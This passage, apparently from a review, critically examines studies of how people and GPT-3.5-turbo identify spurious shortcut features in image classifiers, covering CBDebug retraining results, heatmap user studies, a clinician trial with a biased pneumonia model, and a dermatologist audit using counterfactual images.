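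The prompt's definition alone could explain the extra flags. The general list includes words such as "whiteness" and "blotchy", which do not name a part of a bird. Someone following the prompt literally would flag "whiteness", whereas a student might keep it because many gulls are white. The warning about planted words should have made the students more suspicious, yet they still flagged fewer. So the result does not show that a language model is stricter than people. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the students the prompt's definition or give GPT-3.5-turbo the students' instructions.

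The comparison also covers only the number of flags. The paper does not report how far the students and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed, although the researchers could have calculated this because both judged the same trained models. GPT-3.5-turbo may have flagged everything the students flagged and a few more words, or it may have made largely different choices.

### Removing concepts without retraining

Deleting the flagged words and doing nothing else usually made the models worse. The table shows the average worst-group accuracy of the word-based models, in percent, followed by the standard deviation.

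| Treatment | Waterbirds, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5-turbo | MetaShift, students | MetaShift, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal only | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 79.6 ± 12.7 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 2.2 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 |
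| Augmentation only | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 84.4 ± 4.8 |
| CBDebug (reweighting and augmentation) | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |

The standard deviations for the students and GPT-3.5-turbo are not comparable, so they can't be used to conclude that the language model was the more consistent judge. The students' figures cover six sessions (two students for each of three trained models), so they combine differences between models, differences between students and chance effects in retraining. The GPT-3.5-turbo figures cover three trained models with one set of flags each, so they include no differences between judges. A standard deviation based on three values is also very rough, and the true one could easily be half as large or several times larger. On Waterbirds, CBDebug's standard deviation was much lower with automated flags than with the students'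 flags (6.0 against 16.2), but with reweighting alone the two were almost the same (15.8 against 15.2).

There are only two classes, so guessing would be right half the time. An accuracy of 2.5% means the edited model misclassified nearly every image in one group. Training set the weights of all the concepts together, so removing "lake" from one class and "forest" from the other may leave the remaining weights unbalanced. The model may then give most images the same label regardless of what they show.

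Enouen and Galhotra attribute these results to the short lists of words. A model with 10 to 30 words may have relied on a few backgrounds and made little use of the birds, which would have left it with little information once the background words were removed. PIP-Net has many more concepts, and removing the flagged ones raised its worst-group accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on each dataset. The results for words fell far short of the gain of almost ten points that Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported for deleting words without retraining.

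As with the newsgroup classifier, accuracy after removal is a poor test of how well a judge identifies spurious features. A judge who correctly flags every background word can lower accuracy more at first than one who misses half of them, because the model loses everything it was relying on. On Waterbirds, removing the words GPT-3.5-turbo flagged left the model with 2.5% accuracy, compared with 13.9% for the students' flags. But after CBDebug retrained the models, GPT-3.5-turbo's flags led to a slightly higher average than the students' did.

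Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021). They distinguish faults in the concepts from faults in how a model combines them, and argue that the two need different corrections. Deleting a word changes only how the model combines its concepts, so if the score for "tree-clinging-like body" partly measures trees, deleting "tree" leaves that information in the model.

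Ordinary retraining did not solve the problem either, because the training pictures still had the same bias. In one Waterbirds model, "forest" and "tree" were among the top landbird words. After removal and ordinary retraining, they were gone but "bamboo" had appeared. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The judges see only the words a model is using when they review it, and retraining can bring in other words from the full bank that no one has reviewed.

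Faster methods of updating a model may run into the same difficulty. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical approximations to remove a concept without retraining the model from scratch. If the edited model is close to what retraining would have produced, "bamboo" could still replace "forest".

### How CBDebug uses the flags

CBDebug changes the training data so that the flagged concepts no longer predict the label as well. It works in three steps.

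The original model scores every training image on each concept a student flagged. If the student flagged "beach" and "grass", each image gets two scores. By flagging a few concepts, the student gets information about thousands of images without anyone labeling the backgrounds.

**Reweighting.** CBDebug makes a copy of the dataset in which it shuffles the labels among the images. In the real data, high scores for "beach" usually go with the label "waterbird", but in the shuffled copy they go with either label in proportion to how common it is. CBDebug then trains a second classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of scores and label came from the shuffled copy. The image's weight in retraining is

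*u* = η / (1 − η)

Waterbirds on beaches are more common in the real data than in the shuffled copy, so for these images η is below one half and the weight is below 1. Waterbirds on grass get a weight above 1. To steady the estimates, CBDebug averages over five shuffles and calculates each image's weight using a classifier trained on other images.

Enouen and Galhotra give the average weights that resulted from one randomly chosen student's flags on Waterbirds.

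| Training images | Number | Average weight | Weight needed to remove the link entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column, calculated from the number of images in each group, shows the weights that would make the background useless for predicting the label. CBDebug shifts the weights toward these values, but not nearly far enough. Waterbirds on water still get about 61% of the total weight given to waterbirds, down from 95%. That figure would have to be 26%, the share of all training images with a water background, to make the background useless.

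**Augmentation.** Very large weights can make training unstable, because a handful of images then count for a great deal. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the images that have low weights, which are usually the ones that fit the shortcut. The probability of altering an image is

[(*u*ₘₐₓ − *u*) / (*u*ₘₐₓ − *u*ₘᵢₙ)]^γ

where *u*ₘₐₓ and *u*ₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest weights and γ is usually 2. An image whose weight is halfway between the two has a 25% chance of being altered. For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes five patches belonging to flagged concepts into the image. For the word-based model, it blends the image with a synthetic picture of a flagged concept, in a ratio of three to one. A waterbird on a lake might end up with some bamboo in the picture, and it keeps the label "waterbird" because the judge has said that bamboo should not matter.

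CBDebug then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images, updating the whole network for PIP-Net but only the final layer for the word-based model.

Combining augmentation with reweighting, using the students' flags, raised the word-based models' worst-group accuracy by 26.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.8 on MetaShift. Even after the Waterbirds gain, the retrained models were right only about half the time on their worst group. Augmentation did not clearly help on Waterbirds, since reweighting alone gave slightly higher averages with both sets of flags. On MetaShift, the combination did better than either step alone.

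The concept names are a further reason for caution. After CBDebug retrained the Waterbirds model, its top five waterbird concepts were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". Enouen and Galhotra count these as relevant to the task, and all five name parts of birds. But orange wings and orange napes are not typical of gulls or ducks, so the scores for those concepts may well measure something else. On MetaShift, the retrained model's concepts for "cat" included "bird". A second round of judging could have caught such cases, but the study had only one.

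### Comparison with other repair methods

For PIP-Net, Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with ProtoPDebug, an earlier method from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022). ProtoPDebug collects image patches that show the flagged concepts and penalises the network for responding to them. Its developers reported that it corrected existing faults and prevented new ones on artificial and real data, and that it needed less human feedback than competing methods.

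| Treatment of PIP-Net | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal only | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| Learning from Failure (no flags) | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

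ProtoPDebug left the original models' accuracy essentially unchanged, possibly because it discourages the network from responding to particular patches but leaves the training data biased, so the network can learn other patches of the same background. It may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison because its developers designed it for an earlier type of patch-based network and for flags that apply to one class at a time, whereas the students flagged each concept for the whole task.

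Comparing CBDebug with *Learning from Failure* shows more clearly what the students contributed, because the latter uses no human judgement. It guesses from the course of training which images contradict a shortcut, and gives those images more weight. It gained 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 3.6 on MetaShift, while CBDebug gained 7.5 and 4.9. On MetaShift, *Learning from Failure* therefore achieved almost three quarters of CBDebug's gain without anyone judging a concept. A second automatic method, *Just Train Twice*, produced no gain on either dataset.

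### Whether the disagreement mattered

Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that the students agreed little on which words to flag, but argue that retraining can still work well. There is good reason to expect this on Waterbirds. Suppose one student flags "forest" and "tree" while another flags "lake" and "harbor", so that their flags don't overlap at all. A picture with a low score for "forest" probably shows water, so CBDebug can use either student's flags to tell land pictures from water pictures, and the resulting weights should be similar. The first student's model can still use "lake", but doing so helps less once "lake" no longer predicts the label so well.

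This works because Waterbirds has one shortcut with two values, and many words reveal which value an image has. It would not work as well for a dataset with several unrelated shortcuts, because a student who flagged snow but missed a photographer's watermark would give CBDebug no information about the watermark.

Disagreement about core concepts is also more harmful than disagreement about backgrounds. If a student flags "hooked seabird beak", CBDebug gives more weight to waterbirds without hooked beaks and less to those with them, which teaches the model to ignore a real clue. Enouen and Galhotra accept that inaccurate flags can reduce the benefit. The published agreement figures do not show which kind of disagreement the students had.

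The MetaShift results are consistent with the argument. Agreement was lowest there, at 44.8%, yet worst-group accuracy after CBDebug varied by only 1.3 points across the six sessions. But the original models were already at 84.5%, which left limited room for the sessions to differ. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 16.2 points and the average gain was 26.1, so some students' flags may have led to a much smaller improvement than others'.

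Enouen and Galhotra warn that results for the word-based model depend heavily on the random starting point, which makes it hard to say how much of this variation came from the students. Two students judged each trained model, so a better test would be possible if the paper gave the accuracy for each session. Readers could then compare students who started from the same model and see whether the pairs with the least overlap also had the most different results. With only three pairs per dataset, the comparison would be suggestive at best.

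None of these results measures how often the students were right. Enouen and Galhotra treat the flags as matching the known shortcuts and use the accuracy of the retrained models to compare repair methods. For Waterbirds, they could have scored the flags directly, because almost anyone can tell that "harbor" describes a background and "duck-like body" describes a bird. That would have shown whether two students disagreed because one missed some background concepts or because one flagged bird concepts.

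### Faces and skin lesions

Automated judging made it easy to add two datasets that the students did not see. One was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to distinguish blonde from dark hair and the shortcut was gender. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The original model had relied on "male face" and "female face", but neither was among the top concepts after retraining. The top concepts for dark hair now included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which a person shown the new list would surely have flagged.

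The other was ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs that the model had to classify as benign or malignant. The concepts included eight clinical terms, such as "blue-white veil" and "atypical pigment network". Ideally a dermatologist would have decided which concepts were spurious, but the decisions came only from GPT-3.5-turbo. The appendix includes the task descriptions given to GPT-3.5-turbo for the other three datasets but not for ISIC.

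The known shortcuts in ISIC are dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches, but Enouen and Galhotra gave this model only clinical terms and words for textures. The language model could flag "bubbly" or "lined", which might partly capture gel bubbles or the marks on a ruler, but it could not flag a ruler because the list had no word for one. A dermatologist using the same list would have had the same problem.

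For ISIC, the paper reports the probability that a model scores a malignant lesion higher than a benign one, which would be 50% for guessing. On test images chosen to expose reliance on the shortcuts, the original models scored 39.3%, worse than guessing. CBDebug raised this to 58.0%, but the standard deviation across three models was 11.6 points, so the result can't be distinguished from guessing. Augmentation alone lowered the original score to 18.6%. Enouen and Galhotra made CBDebug alter fewer images in ISIC than in the other datasets because they worried that blending synthetic pictures into medical photographs would make them unrealistic.

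## Whether people notice a shortcut they have not been told about

Enouen and Galhotra told their students that the models "still suffer from shortcut learning", so the students knew there was something to find. People who review a model before a hospital or a company uses it rarely know that much. The model may have no shortcut, and if it has one, they can't know in advance whether to look for a watermark, a piece of equipment or the age of the patients.

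In two experiments, researchers built models with deliberate shortcuts and measured whether explanations of the predictions made people wary. Neither experiment recorded which individual features people flagged. But both included a comparison model without the shortcut, which the studies of students and volunteers lacked.

### A hospital tag, two stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. To produce such networks, they altered the training images for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a signal to the images of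 one class only, either a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

A model counted as having learned the shortcut if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of them to the signal's class. The limit for a normal model was 10%.

Most of the explanations they tested were heatmaps. One method, SmoothGrad, measures how strongly each pixel affects the class score and averages the result over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. To score heatmaps without human judges, the researchers used an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. They defined three measures:

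- *Known-signal detection* compares the shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the heatmaps that the shortcut model and a normal model produce for the same untagged image. Despite the name, a high value means that an engineer with only untagged images would see no cause for concern.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' heatmaps of the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because a model that ignores the tag would appear to rely on it. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

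The table gives the results for SmoothGrad, the heatmap method that Adebayo and colleagues later showed to people.

| Measure | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| False alarm, tag, compared with the ideal heatmap | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, tag, compared with the shortcut model | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
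| Known-signal detection, blur | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

For dog breeds, the heatmap resembled the ideal one almost as closely when the model ignored the tag (0.73) as when it relied on the tag (0.76), so someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The heatmaps were somewhat more informative for bone age. They largely failed on the blur, even when the model depended on it.

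Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut. Their figures are less clear, because the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar (0.33 to 0.41). But the engineer has only one model, so has no second heatmap to compare, and two normal models trained from different starting points might also differ that much.

Another method, TCAV, tests concepts that the engineer chooses. She collects example images of a concept, uses them to find a direction in the model's activations, and calculates how a small step in that direction would change the class score. For bone age, the researchers chose as concepts six regions of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect. With these alone, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones. When they also tested the shortcuts as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the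 stripes but not the blur. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but the engineer must suspect the tag before she can test for it.

The remaining method, *influence functions*, estimates which training images most affected a prediction. Given a tagged test image, it returned more tagged training images when the model relied on the tag. It also returned more images of the correct class, which could make a defective model look more trustworthy.

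### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people for their user study. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 had "major familiarity" with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about potential spurious signals. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

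The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the shortcut model under any explanation method, and that informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. In the uninformed group, all three methods still lowered the shortcut model's median from 4 to 3, and these results are marked in the paper as statistically significant. With influence functions, however, the normal model's median was also 3, so those participants may have become more doubtful about models in general.

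TCAV participants who knew about the signals gave the shortcut model a median rating of 2, compared with 3 among those who did not know. Their median rating for the normal model was also one point lower, at 3 instead of 4. The gap between the two models was one point in both groups, so knowing about the signals may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling a defective model from a sound one. With SmoothGrad and influence functions, knowing about the signals did not change the medians.

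Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. In the informed group, people who saw no explanation gave the shortcut model a median rating one point higher than the normal one, although they could see only the predictions. If that gap is noise, the other one-point gaps could be noise too. The published medians also combine people with very different backgrounds, so they do not show whether the researchers and practitioners did better than the 52 people with no familiarity.

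A low rating also doesn't prove that a participant found the shortcut. They might have given the model a 2 because it confused two breeds, or because the explanation made no sense. Participants' written reasons could distinguish these cases, but the reported analysis covers only the ratings.

### Clinicians with a biased model

The other experiment tested professionals in their own field. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

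The first two of the nine cases included no model predictions, so that the researchers could measure each clinician's starting accuracy. The next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. In the last case, according to The Hospitalist, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

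The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Other versions had different biases, including one related to obesity, according to *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on language models that read medical images.

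In the table, the accuracies with a model are the baseline plus the published change.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% (interval 68.3% to 77.8%) | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
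| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true recovery could easily be zero. Heatmaps added a similar amount, 1.5 points, with the standard model, so there is little reason to think they helped clinicians with the bias in particular.

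Jabbour and colleagues measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients, not whether they flagged the model's bias. A clinician might realise that the model was looking at bones and still let its confident prediction influence the diagnosis, or might ignore the heatmap and reject the prediction because the laboratory results suggested a different diagnosis. The trial still puts a rough limit on how much the heatmaps revealed. If everyone who recognised the bias had diagnosed as well as they did without a model, a gain of 2.3 points would mean that the heatmaps had alerted about one clinician in five, and the top of the interval would mean nearly two in three. The true share could be higher if clinicians often noticed the problem but failed to act on it.

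To notice the shortcut, a clinician had to see that the heatmap's colour lay over bone, think of bone density, connect low density with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. These clinicians were qualified to judge whether bone density matters for diagnosing pneumonia, but they may have had no practice working out from a heatmap that a model was using it.

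### What a warning changes

Most of the flagging studies gave judges an easier task than these two experiments did. A judge who knows that a model has a shortcut only has to decide which feature it is, while one who doesn't know must also decide whether anything is wrong. The results from the students and from the volunteers who pruned image classifiers are therefore better evidence of how well people pick out a shortcut than of how well they notice that there is one.

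A warning can also lead people to flag valid concepts as spurious. A student who marks six of 20 words may have recognised six backgrounds, or may have included a few doubtful words because the instructions implied that there were some to find. Every model the students saw had a known shortcut, so the study could not measure how many concepts they would have flagged in a model without one. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, informed participants gave the normal model a lower median rating in two of the four conditions, which is a hint that a warning makes people suspicious of sound models too.

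Agreement figures also depend on the warning, because judges who flag more words overlap more by chance. Suppose two judges flag words at random, and a warning leads each to mark 10 of 20 words instead of 4. Their expected overlap would rise from about 0.11 to 0.33, and they would look more reliable without having learned anything about the model.

A general warning is still realistic for some purposes. An auditor, for example, knows to look for shortcuts even if nobody knows whether this particular model has any. Naming the likely signal is much less realistic, since an engineer who suspects a hospital tag can add one to some images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues told their informed group about the potential signals, whereas Enouen and Galhotra's students knew only that shortcuts existed. The improvement with TCAV may therefore overstate what the students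 gained from their warning. No group in the clinician trial received a warning, so the trial can't show whether one would have prevented some of the wrong diagnoses.

### Displays other than heatmaps

The human judges may have done poorly because the heatmaps gave them little useful information. The SmoothGrad scores support this, since the heatmaps often marked the tag whether or not the model used it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports similar evidence from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when they saw heatmaps that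 carried no information about it than when they saw no heatmaps.

*Counterfactual* images are a possible alternative to heatmaps. A program alters a picture until the model changes its answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the alteration affects something other than the face's expression, the model may be using a shortcut. Counterfactuals show that a change affects the prediction, which heatmaps cannot do reliably. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the alteration must be large enough for people to notice and should ideally involve only one concept. The medical review describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactuals did better than two kinds of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though higher trust may not be an advantage when the model is biased.

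Concepts expressed in words are another alternative, and recent trials of concept bottleneck models give them some support. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of members of the public recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. One group had no help, a second saw the model's answer, and a third also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", the model had detected. A fourth group could change the concepts and see how the answer changed. Each person judged ten emails, and the model was wrong about two of them.

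Participants classified 76% of the emails correctly without help, 81% with the model's answer and 83% with concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. On the emails the model got wrong, which are the most relevant here, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw concepts they could not change. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the 13-point improvement is much larger than the one the heatmaps gave the clinicians.

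The errors were of a different kind, though, because Bogani and colleagues did not plant a shortcut. Their models can misdetect a concept, such as reporting "time pressure" when an email contains no deadline, and a reader can catch that by checking the message. A model with a shortcut may detect its concept perfectly, for example that a patient is over 80, so the clinician has to object to the use of a true fact. Across their two studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concept models helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls.

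In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026), 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs with a concept bottleneck model that was right about 70% of them. Participants could change the model's scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", but five never did. When participants left the scores alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, more often than its accuracy justified. When they changed a score, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing scores helped participants judge when to trust the model, but participants may also have changed scores because they already disagreed with it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, at 78.6% with changes and 78.0% without.

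The same researchers also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model had something close to a planted shortcut. In its training images, the aces and sevens came from a deck with a different design, but in the game all the cards had the same design. This faulty model's advice was right about 81% of the time, compared with 99% for a model trained on the ordinary deck. Players with the faulty model chose the best move 78.1% of the time when they saw only its advice and 81.4% when they also saw its concept scores. With the sound model, the scores raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0%. The scores seem to have helped people play better, but there is no sign that they helped more when the model was faulty. The players also did not have to identify the card design as the cause of the bad advice.

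Furby and colleagues also report that concept explanations did poorly in two earlier studies that compared kinds of explanation for discovering bias.

### More time and more cases

Participants in these experiments also had few chances to notice a pattern. Each clinician saw only three cases with a biased model. One heatmap over the bones might look like an ordinary error, and a clinician would need to see the same unjustified prediction for several elderly patients to suspect a rule. In *Sparks of Explainability*, participants saw five examples in each of three training sessions. In one experiment, 242 people tried to learn how a biased classifier behaved, and anyone relying only on prior knowledge would have predicted its behavior badly. Furby and colleagues likewise found that people needed several interactions to understand how their model reached its answers.

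Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues varied the number of cases, so it's unclear how much this mattered. Lack of time is probably not the main obstacle. The researcher who screened ImageNet features spent about 4.5 seconds on each and still found many that triggered wrong labels in real photographs. But that researcher was looking for shortcuts and, for each feature, saw five images that shared it.

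### A list of features instead of single predictions

To discover the hospital tag from explanations of single predictions, the engineer has to choose an image with a tag in it. A list of features removes this difficulty, because she can look at the images that activate each feature most strongly, and a feature that responds to the tag will bring up tagged images. Some shortcuts are then obvious even to a reader who wasn't expecting them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of patient records, and visits from a priest were among its strongest predictors.

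Adebayo and colleagues tested a program that automatically cuts images into segments and groups them into concepts. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A judge who read its list of concepts could easily have missed all three signals, just as the crowd workers never saw the hummingbird feeder.

Newer methods may produce better lists. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a classifier's activations for each class into a small set of concepts. For waterbirds, one concept responded to the birds and another to sea backgrounds, and the background concept appeared consistently. In a second test, on digits with a colour bias, models trained without the bias produced no corresponding concept. This could reduce false alarms, because a judge can't wrongly flag a concept that isn't on the list. But the researchers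 identified the spurious concepts by comparing them with known biases, not by asking people.

A person reading the list would still have to recognize the concept as suspect. A priest's visit looks odd among predictors of death, as does a hospital tag among predictors of arthritis. "Low bone density" looks less odd in a pneumonia model because frail, elderly patients do get pneumonia, so a physician could reasonably leave it on the list.

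## Physicians inspecting the features of medical models

Few studies have asked physicians to examine what a medical model has learned and judge whether it makes medical sense. The most thorough is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), in which two dermatologists examined five skin-cancer classifiers. Each dermatologist saw nearly 200 pairs of images for every classifier, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' diagnosis trial saw only three cases from a biased model. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues released a first version of the audit in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and DeGrave (2024) gave a longer account in his doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

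### Altering a photograph until the classifier changes its answer

Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The audit tested how each one distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them.

DeGrave and colleagues first tried three kinds of heatmap but learned little from them except that a classifier may be using the lesion. Many of the signs dermatologists use, such as several colours of pigment or an irregular pigment network, overlap one another or spread across the picture, so highlighting a location does not show which sign the classifier is using. The researchers therefore switched to counterfactual images.

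For each classifier *f* and each of two image collections, they trained a network *G* that takes a photograph *x* and a target *c* from 0 to 9, and returns an altered photograph. Training pushed *G* toward three goals:

- a second network should be unable to tell the altered photograph from a real one;
- the classifier's output *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) should be close to *c*/10 + 0.05;
- altering the photograph back toward its original score should roughly restore it.

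Setting *c* = 0 produces a "benign" version that the classifier should score at about 0.05, and setting *c* = 9 produces a "malignant" version that it should score at about 0.95. Any difference between the two versions should be something the classifier uses.

That last step can fail, as the researchers showed with a planted red dot. They trained a classifier on images without the dot, then added the dot to every melanoma image in the data used to train *G*. Because the dot was correlated with the diagnosis, an earlier version of the method changed it along with the lesion, and a dermatologist would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the dot. The researchers' revised version did not change the dot.

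### What the dermatologists did

The judges were two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience. Both co-authored the audit, and one helped conceive and supervise it. They knew the purpose of the exercise, but the software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers and did not show which version was "benign".

Before the main task, the researchers removed pairs whose two versions fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold. The dermatologists then rejected images with visible flaws introduced by the generating network. An original photograph stayed in the study only if its altered versions passed both checks for all five classifiers. This left 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and 92 taken with ordinary cameras, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

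For each pair, the dermatologists said which version looked more likely to be malignant, then listed the attributes that differed and which version had more of each. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, then worked with the researchers to group these descriptions into a standard list. For the remaining pairs, they could choose from the list or add something new. A set of 20 pairs took about 30 minutes, so each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours for all 960.

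### Relevant, debatable and undesirable attributes

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. But in each image collection, four of the ten leading attributes concerned the skin around the lesion.

| Attribute | Medical assessment in the audit |
|---|---|
| Darker pigmentation of the lesion | Relevant: dermatologists also associate it with melanoma |
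| More colours in the lesion | Relevant |
| Irregular pigment network | Relevant |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Relevant: a specific sign of melanoma |
| Redness | Debatable: a pink rim can accompany melanoma, but also harmless lesions |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Debatable: a possible sign of age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Debatable: may show where on the body the lesion is |
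| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Debatable: may indicate location, age or sun exposure |
| Lighting or colour balance | Almost certainly undesirable |

The dermatologists described differences between images, and the team later assessed the attributes using the dermatological literature and expert opinion. The dermatologists did not independently decide which attributes were spurious. The audit therefore shows what physicians can find in a classifier, but it contains no separate judgments of spuriousness from two physicians to compare.

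A list of attributes would also have hidden one of the faults. On dermatoscope images, which it had never trained on, the academic classifier ModelDerm treated darker pigmentation as a sign that a lesion was benign, the opposite of what dermatologists believe. A judge asked only whether "pigmentation" belongs in a melanoma classifier would have approved the feature. The dermatologists could catch the error because they saw what the classifier counted as more and less malignant.

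### How the audit handled disagreement

The researchers mostly handled disagreement between the two dermatologists by averaging. For each classifier and attribute, they calculated the share of pairs in which each dermatologist noted a difference in a given direction, then averaged the two shares. They called an attribute predominantly malignant if the dermatologists recorded more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign version, and predominantly benign in the reverse case. Either dermatologist could exclude a pair by marking it impossible to assess, which removed 4% of the images.

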